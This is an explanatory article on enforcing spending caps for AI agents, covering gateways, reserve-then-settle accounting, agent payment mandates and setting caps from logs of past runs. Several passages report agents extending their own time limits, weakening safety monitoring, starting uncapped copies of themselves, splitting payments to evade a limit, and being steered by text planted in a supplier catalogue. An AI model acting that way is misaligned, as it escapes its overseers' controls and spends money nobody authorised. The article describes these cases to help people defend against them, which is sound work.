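Faulty meters are a better argument against making caps the default. If AWS had enforced hard caps using its faulty estimates from July 2026, it could have cut off service to huge numbers of customers who owed almost nothing. A provider that makes caps the default would need to check for impossible figures before acting on them and make restarting quick.

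Commercial incentives may also explain some of the reluctance. When customers asked Netlify for a maximum spend setting, a forum user in *Add automated kill switch or rate limiting to prevent excess billing* asked what Netlify would gain from it. Willison's post suggests an answer, since some people refuse to use AWS for personal projects for fear of the bill.

A hard cap makes the most sense as the default for new accounts and experiments, where an interruption does little harm and the owner may not know what normal spending looks like. Most agent runs are more like these than like an online shop. Since the new caps apply to individual projects, a company can put its agents in a project with a hard cap and keep its public website in another that only sends alerts.

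## Enforcing a limit from outside the agent

A spending limit can sit in the agent's prompt, in code the agent can edit, in the program that runs the loop, in a gateway that holds the API keys, in the account with the model provider, or on the card used for purchases. Limits later in this list are harder for an agent to tamper with because it usually has no access to them. But each limit covers only the charges that pass through it, so even a well-protected one can leave most of the agent's spending uncapped.

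| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | Spending it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anyone whose text reaches the model, including the authors of web pages it reads | Everything, unless the program reports costs to the model |
| Code or settings the agent can edit | The agent | Anything that runs outside that code |
| Framework (the program that runs the loop) | Whoever starts the run | Other runs and rented machines |
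| Gateway | The gateway's administrator | Calls that use another key, and rented machines |
| Provider account | The account's owner | Other providers, and recent usage still in the metering delay |
| Payment instrument | The account holder, and the bank or card issuer | Services that bill later |

The last row matters for cloud services. Suppose an agent's card has a $50 limit and the agent rents $5,000 worth of machines. The machines run until the invoice arrives. The card then declines the payment, but the company still owes $5,000.

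### Limits the agent can change

"Spend no more than $40" in a prompt is an instruction to the model, and nothing stops the run if spending reaches $41. A limit in a settings file is stronger because code enforces it, but an agent that can edit the file can change the limit.

Agents have tried to change limits they had access to. In 2024 Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research, had tried to extend the time limit on its own experiments. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

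These few cases don't show how often agents remove limits, and neither company was describing a spending limit. But they suggest that an agent doesn't need to be hostile to remove a limit. A time limit is an obstacle to finishing an experiment, and a budget could be one too. Revoking the agent's permission to edit the limit usually takes very little effort, so it's worth doing even if the problem is rare.

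Enforcing a limit outside the agent only helps if the agent can't change it there. An agent that has the gateway administrator's password can raise the gateway's cap, and one that works in a browser already logged in to the cloud account can raise the account's cap. Coding agents often run with all of a developer's permissions, so it is easy to give them this access by mistake.

Self-imposed budgets are still useful because the agent has information about the task that an outside limit doesn't take into account. After spending $1.50, it might find that the answer is already good enough, or that the job will need $20 and the user should decide whether to go on. A $5 cap in the gateway wouldn't stop the run in either case until the $5 had been spent. An agent that plans around a budget can also leave its work in a usable state, though models vary in how well they do this.

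But runaway spending tends to happen in runs where the agent's judgement has failed. The accounting agent made 15,000 calls over one corrupted record when it could have stopped after five. A developer can use both kinds of limit, for example by telling the agent to aim for $4 and enforcing a $5 cap outside the agent's control.

### Limits in the program that runs the loop

Claude Code's caps on dollars and steps work only in "print mode", according to Anthropic's *CLI reference*. In this mode, which scripts use, the program handles a request without a live conversation and then exits. It has no step limit by default, so a script's author has to set one.

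When total spending, including by subagents, reaches the dollar cap, Claude Code blocks new subagents and stops any still running in the background. This requires version 2.1.217 or later, so a company with older versions on some machines may have weaker caps than it thinks.

The cap can also take effect late. In *When the docs fall short*, the blogger LinuxJedi set a cap of one cent and asked Claude Code for a 2,000-word essay on bees. The program stopped with an error, but by then it had recorded 8.4 cents of spending. The model had written just 48 tokens, so most of the money presumably went on reading Claude Code's own instructions. LinuxJedi infers that the program adds up the cost after each response and stops only once the total has passed the limit. This is one test with an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, but the explanation fits the numbers.

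With a more realistic cap, the overshoot from a single agent is small. If the program checks spending after every response, each agent can exceed the cap by about the cost of one step, which is about 13 cents at step 100 of the earlier cached example. If 20 subagents are all waiting for a response when total spending reaches the cap, the combined overshoot is about $2.70.

A framework cap also resets with each run, so it doesn't limit the total cost of a scheduled script. An agent with command-line access could start a second copy of its own program without a cap, and the first copy probably wouldn't count the second copy's spending.

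### Gateways

A gateway is a server that sits between the agents and the model providers. Each agent gets a "virtual key" that works only at the gateway. The gateway holds the real API keys, forwards the requests it accepts and adds up what they cost.

LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* describes the controls in one such gateway. Administrators can set budgets for a key, a user, a team or a customer, and can cap the cost and number of calls in each agent session. The documentation's example agent gets 25 calls and $5 a session, after which its requests return an error. LiteLLM needs a session identifier on each call to track these totals. The developer's program should set the identifier, because an agent that could choose its own could presumably start a new session and get another $5.

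A key can have several budgets at once, such as $10 a day and $100 a month, so that one day's spending can't use up the whole month's budget. The daily budget resets at midnight UTC. An agent that goes wrong at 11:50 pm UTC could therefore spend $10 before midnight and another $10 soon after.

LiteLLM also limits who can lift a cap. A team administrator can reset a colleague's recorded spending to zero but not their own. An agent should have even less power over its budget. In particular, it should never hold the gateway's master key, which can create keys that have no budget by default.

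The gateway's total is complete only if the agents have no other route to the provider. If someone leaves a real provider key in a file that an agent can read, the agent can call the provider directly, and the gateway won't record that spending. Blocking direct connections from the agent's machine to the provider would prevent this.

A gateway budget can also stop working without anyone noticing. LiteLLM documents several ways this can happen:

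- If the gateway runs without a database, it skips its overall budget check and keeps serving requests. The only sign is a warning in the log at startup.
- Budget checks don't apply to models with a price of zero. This lets people who have used up their budget fall back on a free model, but if an administrator enters zero for a paid model by mistake, that model has no cap.
- When a request exceeds the rate limit for one model, LiteLLM by default sends it to a fallback model if the administrator has set one up. The first model's limit doesn't apply there.
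- An older setting for customer budgets no longer has any effect, so an administrator who upgraded without reading the documentation could have lost a cap.

The first item on the list is an example of "failing open", which means letting requests through when the check can't run. "Failing closed" means refusing them. LiteLLM normally reads each running total from Redis, a fast temporary data store. If Redis restarts from an old copy, the total can drop below the true figure, and spending on a key can exceed its budget until the gateway corrects the total. An optional setting makes LiteLLM also check the main database, and reject requests when neither Redis nor the database can confirm the total.

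That setting is off by default, which makes sense for a product whose paying customers would notice an outage. Failing closed is usually better for agents running unattended, because a few refused calls do little harm and nobody is there to notice that the check is missing.

### Reserving the cost before each call

An agent that makes several calls at once can exceed its budget even when the recorded total is accurate. Suppose an agent has spent $9.40 of a $10 budget and makes eight calls in parallel, each of which could cost up to $0.50. A gateway that checks only past spending compares $9.40 with $10 for each call and admits all eight, so the total could reach $13.40.

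The solution is to set money aside before each call and correct the figure afterwards. This is often called reserve-then-settle:

1. Work out the most the call could cost.
2. Add that amount to the money already spent and the money reserved for other calls. If the sum would exceed the budget, refuse the call.
3. Otherwise, reserve the amount.
4. Make the call.
5. When the response arrives, add the true cost to the money spent and release the reservation.

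In the example, the first call brings the total to $9.90, so the gateway admits it. The second would bring it to $10.40, so the gateway rejects that call and the remaining six.

Steps 2 and 3 have to be atomic, meaning no other call can read or change the totals in between. Otherwise two calls could both read $9.40, pass the check and make a reservation. A database can do both steps in a single command that adds the reservation only if the result stays within the budget.

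With that condition met, the cap holds. Let S be the money spent, R the money reserved and B the budget. The gateway admits a call with worst-case cost w only if S + R + w ≤ B, and then adds w to R, so starting a call never takes S + R above B. When the call finishes at a true cost c, S rises by c and R falls by w. Since c is at most w, S + R can't rise. Spending therefore stays within B however many calls run at once. If the gateway checked only past spending, k parallel calls could take the total to almost B + kw.

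The proof holds only if w is the true maximum. For a model call, that means pricing the whole input at the highest rate that could apply and the output at its longest permitted length. For example, a call to Claude Fable 5.2 with 40,000 input tokens and a limit of 2,500 output tokens costs at most $0.50. The input costs $0.40 if Anthropic charges for writing all of it to the cache, at $10 per million tokens, and the output costs up to $0.10 at $40 per million.

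The true cost is often much lower. If 36,000 of those input tokens are already in the cache and the model writes only 500 tokens, the call costs about 9 cents at Anthropic's usual rate for cache reads. Once the call settles, the agent has spent $9.49, which leaves room to reserve another $0.50. If the second call also costs 9 cents, the total reaches $9.58, and the gateway refuses a third call because only 42 cents remain. The budget had room for six calls at this cost, but reservation allowed only two. On a $10 budget, leaving up to 50 cents unspent seems a reasonable way to keep the agent from exceeding the cap.

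LiteLLM reserves budget for each request by default. When a request includes a limit on output tokens, LiteLLM uses it to estimate the maximum cost. Otherwise it uses the model's own limit, which can tie up a lot of money. At $40 per million output tokens, a call to a model that can write 64,000 tokens reserves $2.56 for the output alone, so a $10 budget allows at most three such calls at a time. Setting an output limit on every request avoids these large reservations.

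LiteLLM makes similar reservations for its token rate limits, but the suggested output estimate there is roughly the 95th percentile of past response lengths, so about one response in twenty would exceed its reservation. That is acceptable for a limit that refills every minute, but it would invalidate the proof for a dollar budget.

LiteLLM can't estimate the cost of some requests in advance. A batch job request contains only the name of a file, so LiteLLM can't price the prompts inside it. It releases the reservation after the job is submitted and records the real cost when the batch finishes, after the money has been spent. Some image and audio requests also have no token price, so LiteLLM checks only past spending for them. An agent with a strict budget shouldn't have access to batch jobs unless something else limits them.

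If the gateway crashes between steps 4 and 5, the reservation may stay in place after the call has ended and block later calls. LiteLLM lets administrators turn reservation off as a temporary fix, but then parallel calls can exceed the budget again. It would be safer to give each reservation an expiry time and, if the true cost never arrives, count the full reserved amount as spent, because the provider may well have charged for a call whose response got lost.

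### Spending limits in agent payments

Agents that shop need a limit on the payment itself, because a gateway can't stop an agent from buying a $900 flight. A card issuer can enforce this limit by declining a payment before the money moves, which is an advantage over cloud budgets.

A single-use virtual card is a card number that works for one purchase. The payments company Stripe issues them to agents through its digital wallet, Link. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent asks to spend a specific amount at a specific seller, the customer approves, and Link returns a credential that works once. The agent never gets the customer's real card number. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, which announced the wallet, said that a person had to review every request and that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could skip the review.

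A customer's approval in Link limits how much an agent can spend, but not what it buys. If a customer approves $60 for a large blue shirt, the agent can spend it on a small red one. Link tells customers that they are responsible for whatever their agent buys, even if it picks the wrong product.

**Payment tokens** stand in for a card or bank account and are unrelated to the tokens that models read and write. The ones in Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* have a maximum amount and an expiry time, and work with only one seller. These limits protect the customer if the seller tries to overcharge or someone steals the token. They do little to prevent the agent's own mistakes, because the agent sets the maximum to match the price of the purchase. An agent that wrongly decides to spend $5,000 can issue a token for $5,000. Someone else has to limit the agent, for example through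 Link's approval step.

**Signed mandates** let a customer set conditions in advance and then leave. The best-known system is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The process has four main steps:

1. The agent drafts the conditions, such as a maximum price and a list of permitted shops.
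2. The customer reviews and signs them on a screen that no language model controls.
3. When the agent finds a match, it signs that specific purchase with its own key and presents both documents.
4. The shop and the payment companies check the purchase against the customer's conditions, and refuse it if it doesn't fit.

The agent can't loosen the conditions the customer signed, because any change would invalidate the signature. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary, predictable code to do all the checks, even when a shop uses an AI agent to talk to customers. It recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish. A sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows up to $200 at one shop for one hour, and the agent uses it for a $199 purchase.

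AP2 can also limit what the agent buys. The customer can sign a list of acceptable items and quantities, and the shop has to check the order against it, which would block the small red shirt.

For repeat purchases, the customer can set a total budget. The company checking the mandate must add the new amount to what the agent has already spent under it, and refuse the purchase if the sum is over the budget. The agent has an exact price before it pays, so there is no estimate to correct later.

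The specification has some weak points. To prevent double spending, it tells agents not to reuse a mandate unless the first purchase failed. But it also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the companies that check mandates should keep their own records instead of relying on the agent to comply. The units are also inconsistent. The price limit is supposed to be a whole number of cents, but one example is 100.50, and the total budget has no stated unit. If one company writes 20,000 to mean $200 and another reads it as dollars, the cap becomes $20,000.

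**Wallet allowances** cap what an agent can spend from a balance over a period. The payments company Dakota can cap an agent's payments both to each payee and in total. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget* explains that scheduled payments count against the allowance before they go out, much like reserving money for a model call. An agent that ignored these scheduled payments could schedule another that Dakota would refuse days later, leaving the payee unpaid.

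By late 2026 some of these controls were in everyday use and others were still in testing:

| Control | Who sets the maximum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate cards for agents | The company | On offer from several firms |
| Link's one-time credentials | The agent proposes, the customer approves | Available to US and Canadian customers |
| Stripe's shared payment tokens | The agent | Private preview, according to Stripe's documentation |
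| AP2 mandates | The agent drafts, the customer signs | Version 0.2, with standards work continuing at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group |
| Dakota's remaining-budget check | Not the agent, if the owner sets the mandate | Beta |

Corporate cards are the most familiar of these. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) lists Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate among the firms giving agents cards, with spending limits, merchant restrictions and approval policies. But an agent can break a company's purchasing rules while staying under the limit. In an example from PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), a company approves a renewal with a named supplier and the agent finds a cheaper quote elsewhere. Switching suppliers needs a new approval, which a dollar limit would never trigger, though a list of permitted merchants would catch the switch.

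The card networks are also building payment tools for agents. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa released a new version of its agent wallet, Visa CLI, in November. Mastercard wants shopping agents to pay with tokens that stand in for the customer's chosen card, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

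Banks can block agents' account access and purchases, which amounts to a cap of zero that neither the agent nor the customer can raise. JPMorgan Chase, citing security risks, blocks outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, *You don’t want rogue agents*, 2026). It also blocks purchases by agents that have a customer's card number, while agents are already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*, 2026). Stripe gets agents' purchases through with one-time virtual cards, but merchants complain that these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept.

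## Setting the level of a cap from the costs of past runs

Even if it is perfectly enforced, a cap set too low stops runs that were about to succeed, and one set too high never stops any. The costs of past runs are the best guide to the right level, as long as the runs are similar enough to compare.

### How much run costs vary

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average, but that average is little help in setting a cap because costs varied widely. One pass through the cheapest benchmark cost $13 on average, and the most expensive cost over $450. On one set of web tasks, two combinations of model and agent program cost $171 and $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only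 two percentage points.

Costs vary much less when the same agent repeats the same task. Smékal (2026, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*) gave the model Kimi K3 five real software issues, each described in twelve ways and at three levels of thinking effort, and ran every combination 15 times. The cost of a run typically differed from the average for its combination by a factor of about 1.34. If these costs follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), a cap at twice the median would stop about 1% of runs.

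Costs varied far more between tasks, with medians ranging from $0.11 for the cheapest issue to $1.16 for the most expensive. The average cost was almost five times as high at the highest thinking effort as at the lowest. A cap at twice the median cost of the most expensive issue would let the agent spend 21 times the median cost of the cheapest one when working on it.

In Bai and colleagues' study of 500 software issues, the most expensive of four runs on an issue cost about twice as much as the cheapest, close to what Smékal's spread would produce. But the largest gap on a single issue was 30-fold, so the most extreme runs may cost more than they would under a lognormal distribution.

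Human estimates of difficulty don't predict token use well. Of the issues that developers expected to fix in under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour. When Bai and colleagues had each model inspect an issue and estimate its own token use before starting, the correlation with actual use was never above 0.39. Every model tended to guess too low, so a cap based on the agent's own estimate would stop many good runs. Two older Claude models also spent more than twice as much on estimating as on doing the work.

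A trial run makes cost predictions more accurate. Smékal predicted the cost of a new issue from one 11-cent run and the cost pattern of the other four issues. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% without the trial run. Multiplying the prediction by 1.9 covered the average cost in 90% of settings. Individual runs vary around that average, so a cap needs another factor of about 1.6 to let 95% of them finish. For a task with a predicted cost of 50 cents, that gives a cap of about $1.54. This is a reasonable starting point for a new type of task, though it rests on one model and five issues.

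### What a larger budget buys

Spending more on a task doesn't reliably produce a better result. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each issue by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. Agents in the most expensive runs kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

Some of those expensive runs succeeded, and a low cap would have turned them into failures, so the costs of past runs don't show that a low cap does little harm. Experiments that vary the budget itself are a better guide. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. The table shows the average gain across six models.

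| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
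| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Extra budget barely helped on SWE-Bench Pro. It was useful on FrontierMath, but that result comes from only 12 problems. In half of the runs, the program also gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, which real users often can't provide. Without that feedback, extra budget raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam by 8.3 points.

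Low budgets understate agents' abilities most on long tasks. In hacking tests described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents failed about 8% of the tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took about twice as many additional tokens as the last. Even at 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

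AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the same effect in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they could handle 14-hour tasks. AISI estimates that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Human working time is therefore useful for grouping tasks that range from minutes to days, even though it predicted little among the mostly short issues that Bai and colleagues studied.

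Evaluators often raise the limit until the score stops improving. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, describes this practice. It makes sense for finding out what a model can do, but someone paying for useful work should usually stop raising the limit earlier, because the last few points of the score may cost more than they are worth.

### From a log of runs to a cap

1. Group runs by task type, model and thinking effort.
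2. Log each run's total cost, including subagents, and whether it succeeded. Also log whether it ended by itself or hit a cap.
3. Choose a quantile, such as the 95th percentile (the cost that 95% of runs stay below). In a log of 100 runs, only five lie above the 95th percentile and one above the 99th, so the higher quantile needs a much longer log.
4. Estimate how many of the runs above that cost would have succeeded.
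5. Set the cap, and raise it if it would stop too many good runs.
6. Repeat the process when the model, the prompt or the price changes.

Suppose the costs of one group follow a lognormal distribution with a median of $1 and a log standard deviation of 1. This spread is wide but realistic for a mix of tasks. The median costs of Smékal's five issues have a log standard deviation of 0.97.

The mean is e^(1/2), or $1.65. It is well above the median because a few runs are very expensive. The 95th percentile is e^1.645, or $5.18, and the 99th is e^2.326, or $10.24. With a cap of k dollars, the mean cost is

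e^(1/2) × Φ(ln k − 1) + k × (1 − Φ(ln k))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first term covers runs that finish under the cap, and the second covers those that reach it.

| Cap | Runs stopped | Mean cost | Most a run can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $1.65 | No limit |
| $10.24 | 1% | $1.60 | $10.24 |
| $5.18 | 5% | $1.48 | $5.18 |
| $3.60 | 10% | $1.37 | $3.60 |

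Lowering the cap from $10.24 to $5.18 halves the worst-case cost but saves only 12 cents on the average run. The cap's main benefit is limiting the damage from a runaway run.

On normal runs, the $5.18 cap may cost more than it saves. The runs it stops would have cost another $3.38 each on average, so if a success is worth $40, the cap saves money only if fewer than 8.4% of them would have succeeded ($3.38 ÷ $40). If a fifth would have succeeded, stopping a run saves $3.38 on average but loses $8 of expected value. The team may still want a cap as insurance, but should probably set it higher.

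A price change can quickly make a cap out of date. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80% after its release. After a cut like that, a $5.18 cap would allow five times as many tokens and stop about one run in 1,750 instead of one in 20. It would barely affect normal runs, but a runaway agent could do five times as much before the cap stopped it.

### What capped runs hide

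A log of capped runs doesn't show what the most expensive runs would have cost. If a run hits a $5 cap, the log shows only that it needed more than $5. Statisticians call such a record censored.

Smékal ran into this problem with an early limit of 60 steps. The limit stopped 112 runs, mostly ones with sparse task descriptions. When Smékal reran them with a limit of 120 steps, 108 completed successfully. Counting the stopped runs as failures would have led to the false conclusion that sparse descriptions make agents fail, when they mostly make agents take more steps.

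Leaving capped runs out of the data makes normal costs look too low. In research on tuning algorithms, *Efficient Benchmarking of Algorithm Configuration Procedures via Model-Based Surrogates* (2017) reports that 11% to 38% of runs hit a cap and warns that discarding them can cause sizeable bias. With agents, the bias could also lower the cap with each update. Suppose a team with the lognormal costs above sets its cap at $5.18, discards the runs that hit it, and sets the new cap at the 95th percentile of the rest. The new cap is $3.65, and the next update lowers it to $2.91, although the agent's work hasn't changed.

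Counting capped runs as if they had finished at the cap also makes costs look too low, as *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2023) explains.

The **Kaplan–Meier estimator**, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive, corrects for this. Spending takes the place of time, and a run "survives" past $3 if it is still going after spending $3. Suppose a team has 200 runs of the same type:

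- 100 runs had a $3 cap. Of these, 80 finished and 20 hit the cap.
- 100 runs had a $6 cap. Of these, 80 finished below $3, 12 finished between $3 and $6, and 8 hit the cap.

Of the 200 runs, 40 (20%) needed more than $3. Only 20 of those 40 were allowed to continue, and 8 of the 20 (40%) needed more than $6. The estimated share of all runs that need more than $6 is therefore 20% × 40%, or 8%. Counting capped runs as finished would give an estimate of 4%, and discarding them would give zero.

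The full method makes this calculation at every cost where a run ended. If d runs ended at a given cost and n runs were still going just before it, the method multiplies the share still going by 1 − d/n.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the method to agents with a limit of 20 steps. It also uses the area under the survival curve up to the limit, which is the average number of steps an agent takes before it ends the episode or reaches the limit. If the curve is drawn in dollars instead of steps, the same area is the mean cost of a run under a cap, so a team can use one log to work out what its runs would have cost under any lower cap.

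Kaplan–Meier assumes that the cap on a run is unrelated to what the run would have cost. The estimate will be wrong if the team gives easy tasks the $3 cap and hard tasks the $6 cap, or if users stop runs that look hopeless. Kaplan–Meier also can't estimate how costs are distributed above the highest cap in the log. In the example, 8% of runs need more than $6, so the 95th percentile is above $6, but the data don't show how far above.

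Giving a small random sample of runs a much higher cap addresses both problems. With the lognormal costs and a usual cap of $5.18, each run in the sample costs about 17 cents more on average. For a team with 1,000 runs a day, a 5% sample would add about $8 a day. The sample would also show how many of the runs that cost more than the usual cap succeed.

### When another dollar isn't worth spending

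A quantile cap ignores how much a success is worth. Let V be the value of a success in dollars, and let h(c) be the chance of success per further dollar for a run that has already spent c dollars. Spending a little more costs $1 per dollar and brings in V × h(c) per dollar on average. The run should continue while

V × h(c) > 1.

If a success is worth $40, the break-even value of h is 1/40, or 0.025. The run should stop when another dollar has less than a 2.5% chance of producing a success.

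We can estimate h by splitting the log into spending bands and dividing the number of successes in each band by the total that all runs, including failed ones, spent in it. The table uses 1,000 uncapped runs with the lognormal costs above and invented numbers of successes.

| Spending band | Runs that enter it | Spent in band | Successes in band | h | V × h at V = $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0–1 | 1,000 | $762 | 400 | 0.525 | 21.0 |
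| $1–2 | 500 | $352 | 190 | 0.540 | 21.6 |
| $2–4 | 244 | $290 | 90 | 0.310 | 12.4 |
| $4–8 | 83 | $164 | 12 | 0.073 | 2.9 |
| Over $8 | 19 | $81 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.5 |

The rule gives a cap of about $8, well above the 95th percentile of $5.18. If a success were worth only $10, the cap would be about $4.

V should not exceed what it would cost to get the same result another way. If a person could do the task for $40, a success is worth at most $40. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed a related measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Beyond that budget the person is cheaper, so a higher cap is hard to justify.

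The rule makes some strong assumptions: unfinished work is worthless, interruption does no harm, and h keeps falling once it drops below the break-even value. The last assumption fails for an agent that spends its first $2 reading files. It has almost no chance of success during that time, so a literal use of the rule would stop it immediately. The solution is to continue if the expected value of successes over some longer stretch exceeds the expected cost of that stretch. The estimates can also be very noisy. The last band contains a single success, and if it had contained three, the rule would have favoured continuing past $8.

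AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest **cost per success**, which is total spending divided by the number of successes. In the table, the $2 cap has a lower cost per success than the $8 cap ($1.89 versus $2.27), but it saves only $454 and gives up 102 successes, worth $4,080 at $40 each. Minimizing cost per success suits a team with a fixed budget and an endless supply of similar tasks, but not one that needs these particular tasks done.

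Software can also decide when to stop an agent based on both its progress and its spending. In *GainCtrl*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to predict how much more a run's score would improve, and stopped the run if the prediction was at or below a threshold. They chose the threshold by replaying complete past runs and picking the cheapest setting that kept the loss of quality within a chosen allowance. In simulated shopping, science and household tasks, the method generally used fewer tokens than a rival monitor for the same quality. These runs had at most 30 steps, so the results may not apply to long runs. But any team with a log of uncapped runs can use the same replay method to compare ordinary dollar caps.

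Stopping runs early often loses more money than it saves when runs are cheap and successes are valuable. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a policy of stopping a run as soon as the model predicted that it could not succeed within its budget. The policy saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If a success is worth $40, a drop of 1.6 points costs an average of 64 cents a run. With a mean cost of $1.65 a run, the policy would have to cut total spending by 39% to break even, but most of its savings come from failed runs.

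*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose what share of successful runs must survive, and reports large compute savings at 90%. But in the example above, losing 10% of the successes would cost about $2,770, while all 1,000 runs together cost only $1,649. A 90% target makes sense only when runs are expensive compared with the value of a success. *StopLoss* (2026) measures cost per success, which is a fairer test than tokens saved because it counts both the successes lost and the cost of monitoring.

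### Starting again instead of continuing

If every run would eventually succeed, restarting saves money on average when a new run has a lower expected cost than finishing the current one. With the lognormal costs above, a run that has already cost $1 takes another $1.77 on average to finish, while a new run averages $1.65. Restarting whenever a run reaches about $1.70 would lower the average cost of a finished task from $1.65 to $1.47.

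Restarting an expensive run helps only if the spread in costs comes from luck. If the run was expensive because its task is hard, a new run will face the same hard task. The log standard deviation should therefore come from repeated runs of one task. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, proved that some restart point always helps when costs are lognormal, but the benefit can be too small to matter. A numerical search found no useful restart point below a log standard deviation of 0.48, and only a marginal gain up to about 0.8. Smékal's factor of 1.34 corresponds to a log standard deviation of just 0.29, so by that standard it would have been pointless to restart those runs because they were expensive.

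Agents can also get permanently stuck, which Lorenz's calculation doesn't allow for. Restarting an agent caught in a loop is clearly better than letting it continue.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share rose only from 67% to 70%, and splitting helped only when the total budget was above about 23 million tokens. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with the split budget. The comparison assumes that someone can tell which of the ten answers is right.

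If an agent can restart, the whole task needs a cap as well as each attempt. An agent with a cap of $5.18 per attempt and three restarts can spend $20.72.

### A cap for the whole fleet

A company that runs many agents also needs a cap on their combined spending, which it can set much closer to the normal level than the cap on each run. Suppose it has 1,000 runs a day with the lognormal costs above and a $5.18 cap on each. The expected total is $1,480, and the standard deviation of a single run's cost is about $1.35. If the runs are independent, expensive and cheap runs mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is $1.35 × √1,000, or about $43.

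A daily cap of $1,650 is about four standard deviations above the expected total. Random variation alone would trigger it about once in 80 years. Without the daily cap, the caps on individual runs would let the fleet spend up to $5,180 a day.

The daily cap catches faults that affect many runs at once. If a broken tool made every run spend its full $5.18, the fleet would hit the daily cap after 318 runs, or about seven and a half hours if runs were spread evenly over the day. It would hit an hourly cap of $100 in under half an hour. False alarms would still be rare, because the expected hourly total is about $62 with a standard deviation of about $9.

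The per-run cap allows a lower daily cap and prevents a single runaway agent from using up the whole daily allowance. Without it, the expected total would be $1,649 and the standard deviation $68, so a daily cap with the same margin would have to be about $1,920. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) describes a similar danger for individual model calls, where one unexpectedly long response can exhaust a shared budget and end service for every later task. With a $5.18 cap, no run can use more than about 0.3% of the daily budget.

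The $43 figure holds only while the number of runs stays the same. If demand rises by 20%, expected spending rises by $296, and the fleet hits the daily cap although nothing is wrong. A company with variable demand could scale the cap to the number of runs, at about $1.65 each, and keep a higher fixed limit in case a fault starts too many runs. A 15% price rise would also push normal spending just over $1,650, even with the $5.18 cap on each run, so the fleet cap needs updating even more promptly than the per-run caps.

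## Per-action limits, cumulative limits and split actions

A limit on each action doesn't limit the total. An agent that may spend up to $50 per purchase can make 40 purchases and spend $2,000. Preventing this requires a cumulative limit, which caps the total across actions however the agent splits them.

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, give the example of a purchasing agent with a limit of $100 per purchase and $250 a day. It buys three things in one day at $90 each. Every purchase passes the $100 check, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit. Checking each purchase separately, however carefully, wouldn't catch this, so the system has to keep a running total.

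*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that reorders supplies for a manufacturer and may spend up to 50,000 rupees an order. Text planted in one supplier's catalogue causes the agent to ignore a rival, so it pays 20% above the market price on forty orders before the monthly review. If each order were for the full 50,000 rupees, the agent would spend 2 million, including about 333,000 in overpayment, without exceeding the limit on any order.

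### Why agents split actions

Suppose an agent with a limit of $500 per payment sends a supplier three payments of $400. It may have split a $1,200 bill to get around the limit. It may have tried to pay $1,200, received an error and looked for another way to finish the job. Or the supplier may have sent three invoices.

The company has spent $1,200 in each case, but the right response differs. Deliberate evasion is a reason to stop the agent and check what else it has done. If the agent was working around a refusal, the original request should go to a person, and smaller payments to the same supplier should wait until that person decides. If the agent was paying three real invoices, the company doesn't need to respond as long as the total fits the budget.

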